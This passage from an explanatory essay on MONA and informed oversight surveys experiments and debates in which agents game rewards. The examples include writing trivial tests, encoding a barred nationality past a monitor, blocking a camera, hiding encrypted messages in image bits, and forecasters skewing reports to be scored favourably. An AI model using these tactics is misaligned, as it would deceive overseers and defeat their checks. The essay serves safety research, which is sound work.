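When Filan put Ngo's argument to Lindner in 2025, Lindner conceded that there may be a policy that earns the highest possible approval at every step and still carries out a long manipulative plan. But he said training would be unlikely to find it, because training improves an agent through small changes, and MONA doesn't reward the early steps of such a plan for what they lead to.

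Filan then invented a case, which he admitted was unrealistic, in which the small changes do lead there. An agent that makes chemicals happens to produce one that is mildly toxic to the brain and makes people feel good. The overseer imagines taking it, feeling woozy and giving a thumbs up. Because she expects to approve later, she approves now. Training then favours slightly more toxic chemicals, and the cycle repeats.

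She has confused the true value of being drugged with what she will report afterwards, the two quantities that came apart in plan C. Each could serve as her rating, and each has its own equivalent reward:

$$M_{\text{value}}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[\text{true value}\mid s,a]\qquad\qquad M_{\text{report}}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[\text{her later report}\mid s,a].$$

If the overseer thinks being drugged is worth −5 and knows she would later report 10, the first formula gives −5 and the second gives 10. An agent that maximizes the second formula is optimizing for the outcome in which she reports approval.

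Lindner replied that a forecast lets the overseer judge an outcome without experiencing it. If a simulator showed her taking the chemical and then praising it, she would be more suspicious than if she gave her rating after taking it. That seems right for chemicals, since watching a simulation of someone taking a drug doesn't expose the viewer to it. It is less clear for Ngo's propaganda, because reading a forecast of a persuasive text means reading the text. Forecasts protect her more from influences that work through events than from those that work through words and arguments.

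In another of Filan's examples, the agent proposes to set up a company or a computer program that will pursue a goal the overseer has checked. The overseer correctly predicts that it will succeed but can't foresee how, and she might hate the method. Lindner agreed that by approving the proposal, she would in effect declare in advance that anything that scores well on that goal is good, so her approval would already reward the outcome. She could refuse to approve new optimizers, but Filan thought it would be hard to say what counts as one, since even talking to a friend sets another mind to work on a problem.

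Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval roughly by how much safety they preserve. The overseer's own predictions come first, then a stronger forecaster's predictions, then simulations of what would happen. In the last method, the overseer lets the whole task play out in the real world and repeats the calculation that ordinary training would have made, so MONA is identical to ordinary training and has no benefit.

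The worry about a stronger forecaster comes from one of the test tasks, in which an agent summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan from the summary. Nationality predicts the correct decision perfectly, so the agent can score higher by hiding it in the summary's wording. If the overseer consulted a prediction market, the traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high score. They are paid to forecast the score, so they have no reason to mention how the agent will get it. To use such a market safely, the overseer would have to have it forecast something closer to what she values, and someone would eventually have to settle the bets without relying on the flawed score.

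### Berries, takeovers and many small judgements

Ngo's simplest example compares two agents that collect berries. The first gets a point for every berry, so it has reason to acquire land, gather equipment and avoid being switched off. The second gets approval for actions its overseer expects to lead to more berries. Ngo argued that if the overseer is right about what leads to berries, she will approve of acquiring land and equipment too, and the second agent will learn the same aims as the first.

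Shah answered that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world for the sake of berries would disapprove, and the agent would stop. No doubt she would, but she would be judging by everything she cares about, not by berries alone. A rule that counted only berries would score a takeover that yields 10,000 berries above a day's picking that yields 50. Ngo could reply that the overseer should put everything she cares about into the reward. Shah's answer was the one he had given about the boat race, that people are better at judging actions than at assigning rewards.

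Turner thought approval had a further advantage. He compared two agents. The first is rewarded for giving him a fun day and might take over the world to guarantee its reward. He approves the second agent's actions if he thinks they will lead to a fun adventure. He accepted that the second agent would learn some instrumental aims, since he wouldn't approve of its breaking itself. But it would seek power on a dangerous scale only if many nearly independent judgements all favoured the steps of a dangerous plan. He thought this possible but wasn't convinced it would happen.

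Ngo denied that the judgements were independent, because the overseer bases all of them on the same forecast of whether the agent's course leads to a fun adventure. How much this matters is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose a dangerous plan has ten steps, and she has an even chance of wrongly approving each one. If her errors are independent, she approves the whole plan about once in a thousand times:

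$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{10}\approx0.001.$$

If all ten approvals depend on one mistaken belief about where the plan leads, and the overseer has an even chance of holding it, she approves the whole plan half the time. Foresight-limited approval probably lies in between, since she uses the same values throughout but considers each step afresh. Informed approval may be closer to Ngo's case, particularly if one forecaster supplies the expected result for every step.

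Turner also objected that manipulating an overseer is not the same as seeking power. Ngo replied that power helps an agent reach valuable states, so an overseer who rates actions by how much they help will tend to approve of gaining power. The overseer could refuse to approve of unauthorized power, but a reward could penalize it just as well if people could notice it equally well in both cases. Turner called this the likely crux of their disagreement and said he had no time to answer it then.

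The water meter example suggests at least part of an answer. Nobody noticed the scheme, yet ordinary training rewarded its first step and MONA did not. Two overseers who are equally able to observe the agent can therefore get different results. The algebra doesn't remove this difference, because their ratings correspond to different rewards. Under informed approval, the difference largely disappears if the overseer accepts a forecast of the high score without learning how the agent will achieve it.

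### Approving after the fact

Shah suggested a way to relieve the overseer of some of the forecasting. The agent could finish a whole sequence of actions, and the overseer could then see everything that followed before approving or disapproving of each action separately. Ngo calls this semi-myopia. The algorithm still reinforces each action only by its own rating, but the rating now reflects what actually happened. Shah noted that most modern reinforcement learning would need little change, because it already waits until the end of a sequence before using the rewards.

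Ngo agreed that this would make approval more competitive, but thought it gave up the protection that myopic training is supposed to provide. Suppose the agent takes $n$ actions that together convince the overseer that the resulting situation is wonderful. Looking back, she approves of all of them, and training reinforces them. Ordinary training would have the same effect by rewarding the last action and passing the credit back to the earlier ones, which the overseer here does herself. In the terms of Theorem 3.1, semi-myopia adds the arrow from later events to approval that MONA leaves out. Farquhar and colleagues exclude semi-myopia for that reason, along with step ratings worked out backwards from outcomes.

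Shah agreed that an overseer worried about manipulation over $n$ actions shouldn't wait that long before rating them. A shorter wait still helps, as when she sees the menu open after a mistaken click on a restaurant's website. Ngo objected that a short wait can't remove the danger entirely, because the overseer still has to forecast what happens afterward, and the forecast can mislead her in the ways he had described. But a short wait does limit how much of the evidence the agent can alter before she looks. The page that opens after a click is hard to fake in one step, whereas the agent has much more time to fake a year of water records. An overseer who waited for those records before rating plan C would give it a 12.

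## What experiments show as approval comes to depend on results

An overseer can wait for a year of water records and base her rating on results, or she can rate today using only her own foresight. Several options lie in between. Farquhar and colleagues rank the safety of six ways of producing approval, which differ in how much the approval depends on the outcome the agent would achieve. They expect more dependence to bring less safety and higher measured rewards, some of them earned by cheating. The ranking is largely conjecture because their experiments cover only a few of the six.

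### Six ways of producing approval

The water meter example can show how the six differ. The agent first either services the meters, after which the best later score is 5, or recalibrates them to miss contaminants, after which the best is 12. Suppose the overseer's approval is her estimate of the later score, plus one point for routine servicing.

| How the overseer produces her approval | Approval for servicing | Approval for recalibrating |
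|---|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the task herself | 6 | 5 |
| She predicts how useful the step is if the agent carries on | 6 | 5 |
| She asks a stronger forecaster | 6 | 5 or 12 |
| She finishes the task herself in a simulator and takes the score | 6 | 5 to 12 |
| She has the agent finish the task in a simulator | 6 | 12 |
| She has the agent finish the task in the real world | 6 | 12 |

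Having the overseer predict how she would finish the task herself is one of the safest methods and the most restrictive. Assuming that the agent will carry on is less restrictive. Farquhar and colleagues used this assumption in their main experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases. With either method, the overseer sees no point in the odd recalibration, because she expects standard treatment to score 5 whatever happens to the meters. Servicing therefore wins by its one extra point.

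Informed approval begins with the stronger forecaster, which might be a prediction market, a research team or the agent itself. If the forecaster discovers the scheme but reports only the score, as the traders in the loan example might, the approval for recalibrating is 12. MONA then limits the agent to plans that the forecaster understands, but this doesn't help the overseer if the forecaster doesn't tell her what it knows. So she has a trust problem even before any simulated or real result affects her rating.

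Finishing the task herself in a simulator looks safer than it is. She would never knowingly spoil the water, but she might do it by accident. Let $q$ be the chance that, with the meters recalibrated, she sees spotless trial readings from the cheap process and adopts it. The average simulated score for recalibrating is then

$$5(1-q)+12q=5+7q,$$

which is more than 6 if $q$ is above 1/7, or about 14%. This method therefore blocks schemes she would almost never complete, and rewards schemes she might complete without realizing it. It also gives the agent a reason to nudge her towards completing them.

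If the agent finishes the task in a perfect simulator, it has much the same incentives as under ordinary training. Real simulators leave things out, and training can't teach the agent to exploit what is missing. Farquhar and colleagues call this protection better than nothing, but add that designers might as well use ordinary training inside the simulator. The last method, in which the agent finishes the task in the real world, is ordinary training.

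An overseer who uses the agent's forecasts may be further down the table than she thinks. When the agent forecasts how its plan will turn out, it takes into account what it will do next. If she rates the plan only by its predicted score, she is in effect letting the agent finish the task in a simulator, which is the agent's own forecast. If she also learns how the score comes about and judges that by her own values, she is much closer to the second row, even if the forecast is the same.

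### Easy tests

In the Test-driven Development experiment, a language model writes ten tests for a programming problem. It then writes a program, which the researchers score with those tests. This imitates a situation in which people need an agent's help to measure its work. The model can cheat by writing tests that are correct but trivial. For example, if the program is supposed to count something in a list, the model can test only the empty list and then write a program that always returns zero.

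The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model Google has long since superseded, on 649 short Python problems and kept 500 others for evaluation. Each problem came with ten to twenty reference tests. A fixed copy of the same model rated the agent's tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for coverage. The program's score was the share of the agent's tests that it passed, and this score had ten times the weight of the rating.

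Some invented scores show why the two kinds of training lead to different behaviour. Suppose thorough tests earn a rating of 0.95 and the program passes 60% of them, while trivial tests earn 0.90 and the program passes them all. Leaving aside small penalties for length and formatting, the totals are

$$0.1\times0.95+0.60=0.695\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1\times0.90+1.00=1.09.$$

Ordinary training reinforces the trivial tests because they lead to the higher total. MONA compares only 0.095 with 0.090 in the first step, so it reinforces the thorough ones.

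Across ten random seeds (repeated runs with different random choices), the ordinary agents earned more measured reward than the MONA agents but wrote worse programs, as judged by the reference tests. Both kinds of agent tried the cheat during training, so failure to discover it does not explain why the MONA agents avoided it.

The rater may have helped, however. Nobody told it to reward coverage, but Lindner suspects that it gave thorough tests higher ratings anyway. He told Filan that this was probably the main reason the MONA agents didn't write trivial ones. The team didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Trivial and thorough tests could earn the same rating there, and the outcome would depend on the model's existing habits. Lindner defends the rater as a fair stand-in for a person, who would find it odd to see nearly the same test ten times. That is plausible for programming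 tests, because programmers know what good ones look like, but less plausible for an unusual pumping schedule, because the overseer has no such sense of what is normal.

Gemini was already so good at these problems that training could hardly improve it, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They think this affected its learning in subtle ways. Some of the improvement under MONA may therefore reflect ability the model already had but was told not to use.

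### Loans and a barred attribute

The second experiment is the loan task, in which the agent decides from its own summary and may not use the applicant's nationality. A monitor, a frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, penalizes any mention of nationality in the summary, even an indirect one.

To make the temptation strong, the researchers invented the applications. They first marked each applicant as a good or bad risk according to whether income exceeded expenses. They then reversed 30% of the marks at random and assigned nationalities to match the final marks. Cash flow therefore gives the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without nationality is

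$$0.7\times1+0.3\times(-1)=0.4,$$

while an agent that uses nationality can reach 1.

Over five seeds, the ordinary agents' scores were close to perfect, while the MONA agents reached about 0.4. To confirm the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, leaving the correct decision the same. The MONA agents' scores barely moved, but the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, which showed that the barred attribute had influenced their decisions.

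This is the best evidence for MONA's central claim, because MONA changed the agent's behavior without anyone detecting the violation. The monitor gave both kinds of agent an average penalty below 0.002 out of 1, so an overseer who relied on it would have thought both were following the rule.

Filan was puzzled that MONA worked so well, because the decision step still rewards the agent for using any accidental trace of nationality in its own summary, and summaries of different applications are bound to differ in small ways. Lindner guessed that the model hadn't been trained hard enough to pick up such traces, or wasn't good enough at it. He thought harder training might still teach it to use them, although an agent is less likely to accidentally pass on anything more complicated than a choice between two nationalities.

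Filan also asked why the MONA agents' summaries were useful, since their training never rewarded them for including what the decision would need. Lindner thought the model probably did this already. The applications were short, with perhaps five to ten relevant facts. So the task required very little foresight from the overseer, whose approval covered only the ban on nationality. The experiment shows that approval can block a bad plan, but it provides much less evidence about whether approval can teach an agent a good one.

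A commenter on the researchers' announcement asked whether the overseer might do just as well by choosing the actions herself. Farquhar and colleagues replied that true performance rose during MONA training in both language-model experiments. In the loan task, the agent and the overseer started as the same model, so the rise suggests that the agent did better than its overseer would have. But the researchers acknowledged that some of the feedback didn't come from the overseer, such as whether a program ran or a loan decision was correct. An overseer forecasting the state of the pipes in year 15 would have no such check.

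### Longer horizons and noisy foresight

The third experiment allows for longer plans, but in a toy setting. An agent on a small grid, usually four squares by four, has up to 50 moves to push a box into a hole. A camera points at the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both into the hole. Each box earns 1 point and each move loses 0.01. The second box therefore offsets the penalty for 100 moves, so cheating always earns more reward if there is time. The researchers wanted only one box in the hole, and their own scoring, which the agent never saw, deducted a point for the second.

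To produce the approval from this true scoring, they worked out the best honest policy, calculated how well it would do from every position, and gave the agent those values as the overseer's foresight. They then computed the agent's best behaviour exactly for different optimization horizons, where a horizon of one move is MONA and a horizon of 50 is ordinary training. With perfect foresight, the MONA agent did the task as intended. Agents with long horizons blocked the camera.

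To imitate a worse overseer, the researchers added random noise to the values. In one test the noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, which is enormous in this setting. Moving towards the goal instead of away from it shortens the remaining journey by about two moves, worth 0.02 points. If the values of two positions have independent errors of this size, the overseer ranks them correctly with probability

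$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.02}{0.9\sqrt2}\right)\approx0.506,$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. She is then barely better than a coin toss, and a MONA agent that follows her wanders about. A longer horizon helps because the agent can see the real reward for itself. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find an intermediate horizon at which the agent usually did the task without cheating.

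The experimenters also removed the approval altogether. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it cheated less than an agent with very noisy approval. Bad foresight can therefore be worse than none, presumably because random errors in the approval sometimes reward the agent for reaching positions from which it can block the camera.

Treating human error as random noise is rather optimistic, though, because the errors here were independent from one position to the next. An overseer who believes falsified water records repeats the same mistake, and an agent can make plans that rely on it.

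The longest safe horizon depends on how hard it is to cheat. In another version, the agent needed one, two or three semi-transparent boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer its horizon could be before it cheated. Making the grid larger changed little, because the honest task became longer too. Designers could choose a safe horizon if they knew how many steps the shortest cheat takes. Outside a toy environment they won't know this, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a cautious guess.

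The researchers repeated the basic comparison with a neural network that learned by trial and error. Ordinary training produced cheating in two of three trials, and the third agent earned far less measured reward. MONA produced the intended behaviour. When the researchers started from a network that always cheated, MONA removed the cheating in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch. This second test rules out the possibility that MONA works only by keeping agents from discovering the cheat, at least when the approval is perfect.

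### When a frozen model supplies the result

In all these experiments, the approval came from a judgement or a calculation that did not use the measured score. Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on results. They returned to the loan task and had a frozen model, one that no longer learned, read each summary and make a decision. They then used the score for that decision as the approval for the summary. This method corresponds to the row of the table in which the overseer finishes the task herself, with the frozen model in her place.

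Training was still myopic. When the agent wrote a summary, it received no reward for its later decision, so it had no reason to cooperate with its future self. Yet the multi-step cheating returned. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, they found that the decisions again depended on it.

The agent had learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use the barred attribute. Nobody had trained the frozen model to cheat, and it may not have recognized what it was doing. The overseer in the simulator is in the same position when she adopts the cheap process after seeing readings that show no problems.

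A little algebra suggests why the agents learned this so quickly. If the frozen model makes the correct decision with probability $p$, the summary's expected approval is

$$p-(1-p)=2p-1.$$

At 70% accuracy this is 0.4, and at 71% it is 0.42, so any change to the summaries that helps the frozen model even slightly raises approval immediately. Lindner had answered Ngo that MONA gives the early steps of a bad plan no credit for what they lead to, but here the approval gave them that credit. The theorem about control incentives still applies, but it does not remove the agent's incentive to raise its approval, which now included the flawed score.

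This result is strong evidence against rating an action by its predicted score. It is weaker evidence against informed approval in general, because the experiment had no overseer who asked why the frozen model's decisions were so good. Someone who knew that cash flow settles only 70% of cases would be suspicious of a forecast of 90%, but people seldom know how well an honest agent could do.

A commenter who had worked on MONA described his similar idea for making a model's written reasoning more faithful. A weaker model takes over after each step of a stronger model's reasoning, and the stronger model's reward depends on how well the weaker one then does. He saw tying the reward to real outcomes as an advantage. One drawback he listed was that the stronger model might manipulate the weaker one into multi-step cheating, which the loan experiment shows can happen.

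Results can also influence approval through the overseer's training. Another commenter proposed that a trusted but weaker model make the decisions, while a stronger model learns to give advice that the weaker one likes. The weaker model could keep learning which advice works. Shah replied that if designers train the weaker model to succeed at the task, it will learn to accept whatever the stronger one recommends and stop constraining it. According to a second reply, the stronger model would end up proposing the actions that maximize the reward, and the weaker one would carry them out. The weaker model would still approve each action before it had any results, but training on past results would have shaped its judgment.

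### An overseer that learns to recognize cheating

In Heath's camera grid world follow-up, the reference figures for ordinary training and for MONA with exact approval come from data the original team released. They confirm what the team recorded but do not come from an independent rerun.

| | Ordinary training | MONA with exact approval | Heath's best learned overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
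| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 1,536 |

His learned overseer consists of two simple classifiers, which he trained on sampled moves. One estimates the probability that a move belongs to intended behaviour, and the other that it belongs to cheating. The approval is the difference:

$$r^A=p_{\text{intended}}-p_{\text{cheating}}.$$

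For instance, a move with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 earns 0.2, while one with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.6 earns −0.55. This is a forecast, but of something close to what the designers care about. The frozen model in the loan task relayed a flawed score, whereas Heath's overseer gives a move a lower reward if it looks like the start of a cheat. However, someone has to be able to recognize cheating in the training examples, which is easy in a grid world but which people can't do in the situations MONA is meant for.

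None of the learned overseers in Heath's trials led to strong cheating, but the training was too short for this to mean much. It lasted 1,536 steps, or about 31 full-length episodes of 50 moves, while the original runs had the equivalent of some 20,000 episodes. Heath's best agent averaged −0.363 on the true scoring, compared with −0.5 for an agent that wanders for all 50 moves, so it had barely begun to learn the task. It was unlikely to manage a plan that requires two boxes when it couldn't yet push one into a hole.

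Heath acknowledges this. He also suggests that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything. With longer training, the agent might learn either to do the task or to exploit the classifiers' mistakes. Most of his results come from single runs in one toy environment. He worked alone and used language models to help write the code and run some of the experiments, but he published the settings and outputs so that others can check them. His work is most useful as a set of tools for a larger study. He proposes extending it to approval based on simulated results, with either the overseer or the agent finishing the task. That would show whether the failure in the loan experiment also occurs over longer plans.

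### Showing raters the consequences

Other researchers have found that simulated results can improve ratings. When chatbots are trained on human feedback, people usually rate an answer as soon as they have read it, but an answer that pleases them then can serve them badly later. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues therefore show raters a simulation of what happens after the answer, and train the model on the ratings they give after seeing it. They call this method hindsight simulation.

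Tests of the method covered three tasks in which an AI advises people, and included experiments with human participants. The method produced advice that was significantly more useful to people than advice from models trained on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied. There was also some evidence that the improvement carried over from one task to another.

Simulated results helped here but made things worse in the loan experiment because they revealed different things. Suppose a homeowner asks whether a heating system will suit her house, and the chatbot says yes. She rates the answer 8, but after a simulated winter in a cold house she lowers the rating to 2, which is about what the answer was worth. The simulation corrects her because she can feel the cold. Plan C corrupts the records she sees, so they raise her rating from 4 to 12 although the true value is −20.

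In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues discuss hindsight simulation as a remedy for flattery, one of the single-step problems that MONA leaves open. They argue that for superhuman systems it is safer to keep results out of the approval and deal with single-step cheating in other ways, such as giving the overseer better help. Their frozen-model experiment supports this argument, but it doesn't show that hindsight would have done harm in the advice tasks, where the simulated consequences gave people a better view of their own interests.

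The choice between the methods therefore depends partly on whether the agent can affect what the overseer will see at the end. A simulation may correct her worst mistakes if it can't, but if it can, each added month of simulated records may make her more confident in the wrong plan. Even when nobody interferes with the evidence, according to *RLHS*, a simple simulation may miss how causes and effects are connected in long processes with many stages. Liang and colleagues leave simulations that adapt to such cases for future work.

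### Better forecasts over a long horizon

None of these experiments tests an honest forecaster that sees further than the overseer on a long, realistic task. The camera grid world comes closest, because perfect approval there is a flawless forecast of up to 50 moves. But the researchers calculated that approval from the reward they wanted, so the forecaster couldn't have had other aims or been answering a slightly different question. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and the raters were copies of the model the agent started from. Hindsight simulation gave people more information, but the study tested advice to users rather than long plans by an agent that could act in the world.

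A direct test would need a task whose true value the researchers know but the overseer can't see, and a forecaster that predicts this value better than the overseer does. One group of overseers could receive only the forecaster's predicted score, while another could also receive an account of how the agent would achieve it. If cheating returned only in the first group, the case for informed approval would be much stronger. The plans would have to be long enough for the agent to interfere with the evidence, because otherwise the two groups might do equally well.

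The MONA team had struggled to train language models on more realistic tasks, but Lindner told Filan that he expected this to be much easier by 2025, when agents already did reasonable things before any such training. He would pick a task that people want done, try to build the best agent for it, and compare ways of producing approval along the way, rather than set out to design the ideal experiment on kinds of approval.

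Lindner also wants to study models trained to reason at length before answering, which often get a reward only at the end. Odd habits in the reasoning might help such a model reach a high reward, much as a particular summary helped the loan agents. Designers could respond by rating how good each reasoning step looks. If they still added up the rewards, he warns, the visible habit might disappear while the model kept doing the same thing in a form no rater could see.

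## Whether the overseer can trust forecasts she cannot check

Informed approval is only as safe as the forecasts behind it. When the agent forecasts that plan B will gain the city 9, the overseer can't follow the pumping schedule herself. If she waits until year 15 to see whether the plan worked, she is judging by results again. She needs some other reason to believe the forecast. The obvious reason would be that she, or her team of helpers, is cleverer than the agent and would notice if something were wrong.

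### Why a cleverer overseer can still miss something

An overseer who is more intelligent than an agent may still be unable to tell what it has done. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine a program that writes novels for a human judge who is more intelligent than it by most measures. The program takes an existing novel and disguises it with a simple rewriting scheme. Anyone with both books side by side would see the plagiarism, but the judge doesn't know which book to compare, and a text search finds nothing. Taylor and colleagues credit Christiano with the general point that some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. They call the problem of training an agent to act in ways its overseer can accurately assess "informed oversight", and they think approval-directed agents depend on solving it.

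In a second example, a program draws pictures of cats, and its overseer has to make sure it isn't hiding messages to an outsider in the last binary digit of each pixel's colour. In an honest picture those digits are random. If the program encrypts its message so that only the outsider can read it, the digits still look random, and the overseer can't tell the two kinds apart no matter how intelligent she is. She has to give both the same rating, so the program gains nothing by being honest.

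Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the requirement more formally. Let $U(y)$ be the real value of an output $y$ and $R(y)$ the overseer's rating. Maximizing $R$ is as good as maximizing $U$ if the rating is an efficient estimate from the agent's point of view, meaning roughly that the agent can't predict where the rating is too high or too low. This can fail even if the agent is less intelligent than the overseer, because while choosing $y$ it may think of things the overseer doesn't. Suppose the agent fills in part of a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions, and the overseer wants to know whether those entries can be extended to a full solution. She can solve the puzzle herself, but her solution will probably differ from the agent's, in which case she still won't know whether the agent's entries can be completed.

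The Sudoku is the easier case, as a comment on the page points out, because the agent can show the overseer its full solution. There is no such short proof that a cat picture is innocent, although there may be a short proof that it isn't. Plan B resembles the Sudoku to the extent that the agent can hand over the engineering behind the pumping schedule. Plan C is more like the cat picture. The fact that the meters drift is enough to rule it out, but no argument the agent gives for a plan can prove that no such fact exists. The overseer therefore depends on the agent to volunteer the arguments against its own proposal.

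Taylor and colleagues discuss Christiano's suggestion that the agent submit a report with each action. For a novel, the report could list the books it copies from or refers to. That would expose plagiarism but not a hidden message, and nobody knows what form of report would be open-ended enough to reveal an offence the designers hadn't thought of. The agent also needs a reason to write a damaging report, and the bonus for explanations that Saunders analysed had trouble providing one.

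The overseer could instead look at the agent's reasoning directly. If she could see everything the agent considered, she would have all its information and could use it in her ratings. But she would have to understand how the agent reasons, which Arbital's page treats as a serious limitation because the method would depend on each agent's design.

### Getting the agent to report what it believes

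In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, took up the problem of extracting this information. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. An AI controls the building's many locks and devices. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the security camera will show. People judge whether the forecast footage looks good, and the AI searches for actions whose footage they will like.

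Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the footage would look fine. Yet the predictor must in some sense have computed that this would happen, or it couldn't have forecast the footage correctly. So Christiano and colleagues would add a second part, the reporter, that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. If the answer were "no", the overseer could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

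The reporter is hard to train because people can label only cases they understand, such as those in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Two different reporters would do equally well on such cases. The direct translator puts the predictor's conclusion about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator reports what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions.

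In the water example, the question would be whether the water is clean:

| Plan | Condition of the water | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | Clean | Yes | Yes |
| A crude plan that contaminates the water and visibly smashes the meters | Contaminated | No | No |
| C | Contaminated | No | Yes |

Only plan C separates them, just as it alone separated forecasts of true value from forecasts of the overseer's later report. She can't put plan C in the training set with the right label, because she would label it clean.

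The overseer's labelling mistakes would lead training to favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If she labels 10,000 cases and gets 20 wrong, a perfect human simulator's answers still match all her labels, but the direct translator's answers differ on those 20. Even if she made no mistakes, Christiano and colleagues see no obvious reason why training should find one reporter before the other.

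Translation may also be harder than simulating a person. In their simplest test case, the predictor and the person each reason with a network of connected facts. The person's network might record the diamond's location as a single fact, such as "inside the vault", while the predictor's might record what is at every point in space. Translating from the predictor's network to the person's is easy in this case, but it could be much harder if the predictor understands pipe wear through quantities that engineers have no names for. If simulating a person is simpler than translating such a predictor, training that prefers simple solutions will tend to produce the simulator.

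One kind of proposal submitted for a prize from the Alignment Research Center relied on the fact that a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, whereas a translator's answers also change with what is happening off camera. Designers could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state. *ELK prize results* describes how this can fail. A reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds that a person would think consistent with the footage, and answer as if that world were real. Its answers then vary as much as the designers want without being more truthful.

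This counterexample shows that a bad reporter could pass, but not that ordinary training would produce one. ARC deliberately tests methods against even unlikely failures, with one researcher proposing a method and another trying to describe a case in which it fails. A method that fails this demanding standard might still work on real systems. But an overseer deciding about a city's water would want to know which reporter she had before relying on it, and she can't find out from the cases she can label.

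She could add independent sources of evidence. If plan C corrupts the fixed meters, she might ask the predictor what a laboratory would find in water drawn by hand from a tap. Taylor and colleagues discuss a related idea, using the example of a camera fooled by a printed picture of a sandwich. The picture looks like a real sandwich to the camera, but moving the camera would reveal the difference. The method fails if the agent can control every later observation, for instance by connecting all its sensors to a simulated world. Christiano and colleagues favour extra sensors but don't want to depend on them, since a search for plans that look good will also find plans that fool the additional cameras.

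The other way out they mention, which is close to foresight-limited approval, is to avoid systems that choose incomprehensible plans by their predicted consequences. But they worry that such systems may prove so effective that somebody will have a strong incentive to build them anyway.

### A forecaster that gains by being believed

If the overseer can't extract the agent's beliefs directly, she can try to give the agent an incentive to state them. Whether this works depends largely on what she rewards. An agent rewarded only with her approval gains by persuading her. If its plan has a 60% chance of working, it may do best to forecast 95% and add a convincing explanation.

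A separate forecaster can receive its reward for accuracy instead. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, traces this method to Glenn Brier's work on weather forecasts in 1950. Let $r$ be the reported probability of success, and let $o$ be 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it fails. The forecaster's loss is the squared error, $(r-o)^2$. If it believes the true probability is $p$, its expected loss is

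$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=p(1-p)+(r-p)^2.$$

The report $r$ doesn't affect the first term, and the second is smallest when $r=p$. An honest report therefore minimizes the expected loss, and economists call a scoring method with this property proper. For the plan with a 60% chance, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.24, while a report of 95% has one of about 0.36.

This works well for the weather because the forecast doesn't change whether it rains. But an overseer uses forecasts to decide what to do, so they affect which outcome anyone will observe.

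### When forecasts decide actions

Suppose the overseer needs a pumping station repaired before winter and can hire one of two contractors. The forecaster knows that contractor A has a 10% chance of finishing in time and contractor B has a 60% chance. The overseer hires whichever contractor has the higher forecast, then scores that contractor's forecast by squared error. Nobody will know whether the other would have finished in time.

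| Forecaster's report | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Hired | Forecaster's expected loss | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10% | 60% | B | 0.24 | 60% |
| Dishonest | 10% | 5% | A | 0.09 | 10% |

The forecaster gets contractor A hired by reporting 5% for contractor B. This lowers its expected loss from 0.24 to 0.09, because A's failure is nearly certain and therefore easier to predict. The false forecast for B is never tested because B isn't hired, and the forecast for A was true. Many of the overseer's repairs would be late, but if she reviewed the forecaster's record, she would find it well calibrated, meaning that things it gave a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time.

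This can happen even if the forecaster has no preference for late repairs, because training that reduces its measured loss will reinforce whatever reports lead to predictable results.

A slightly different distortion appears when several experts trade forecasts in a market. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind power. The market gives solar a two-in-three chance of a profit and wind a two-in-five chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but knows that solar has only a one-in-three chance. The market pays her for how much she improves the forecast for the investment the company chooses, and cancels the bets on the other.

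If she tells the truth, the forecast for solar falls below the one for wind, the company invests in wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she corrects the solar forecast but also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which her own information showed to be the worse investment. She can then expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. Her information is valuable to the company because it is a reason not to choose solar, but the market rewards her for it only if the company chooses solar.

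According to *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012), ordinary proper scoring fails because only one decision gets made, so the outcomes of the alternatives stay unknown. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats success and failure alike, gives a single forecaster the right incentives. Squared error is one such rule. Under it, an honest forecaster has the same expected loss whether an action has a 10% or a 90% chance of success, so the forecaster has no incentive to prefer the good action to the bad one.

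### Paying for success as well as accuracy

An obvious repair is to drop the symmetry and give the forecaster one point whenever the action succeeds, in addition to the penalty for error:

$$S(r,o)=o-(r-o)^2.$$

If the action has a true chance $p$ of success, the expected score is

$$p^2-(r-p)^2.$$

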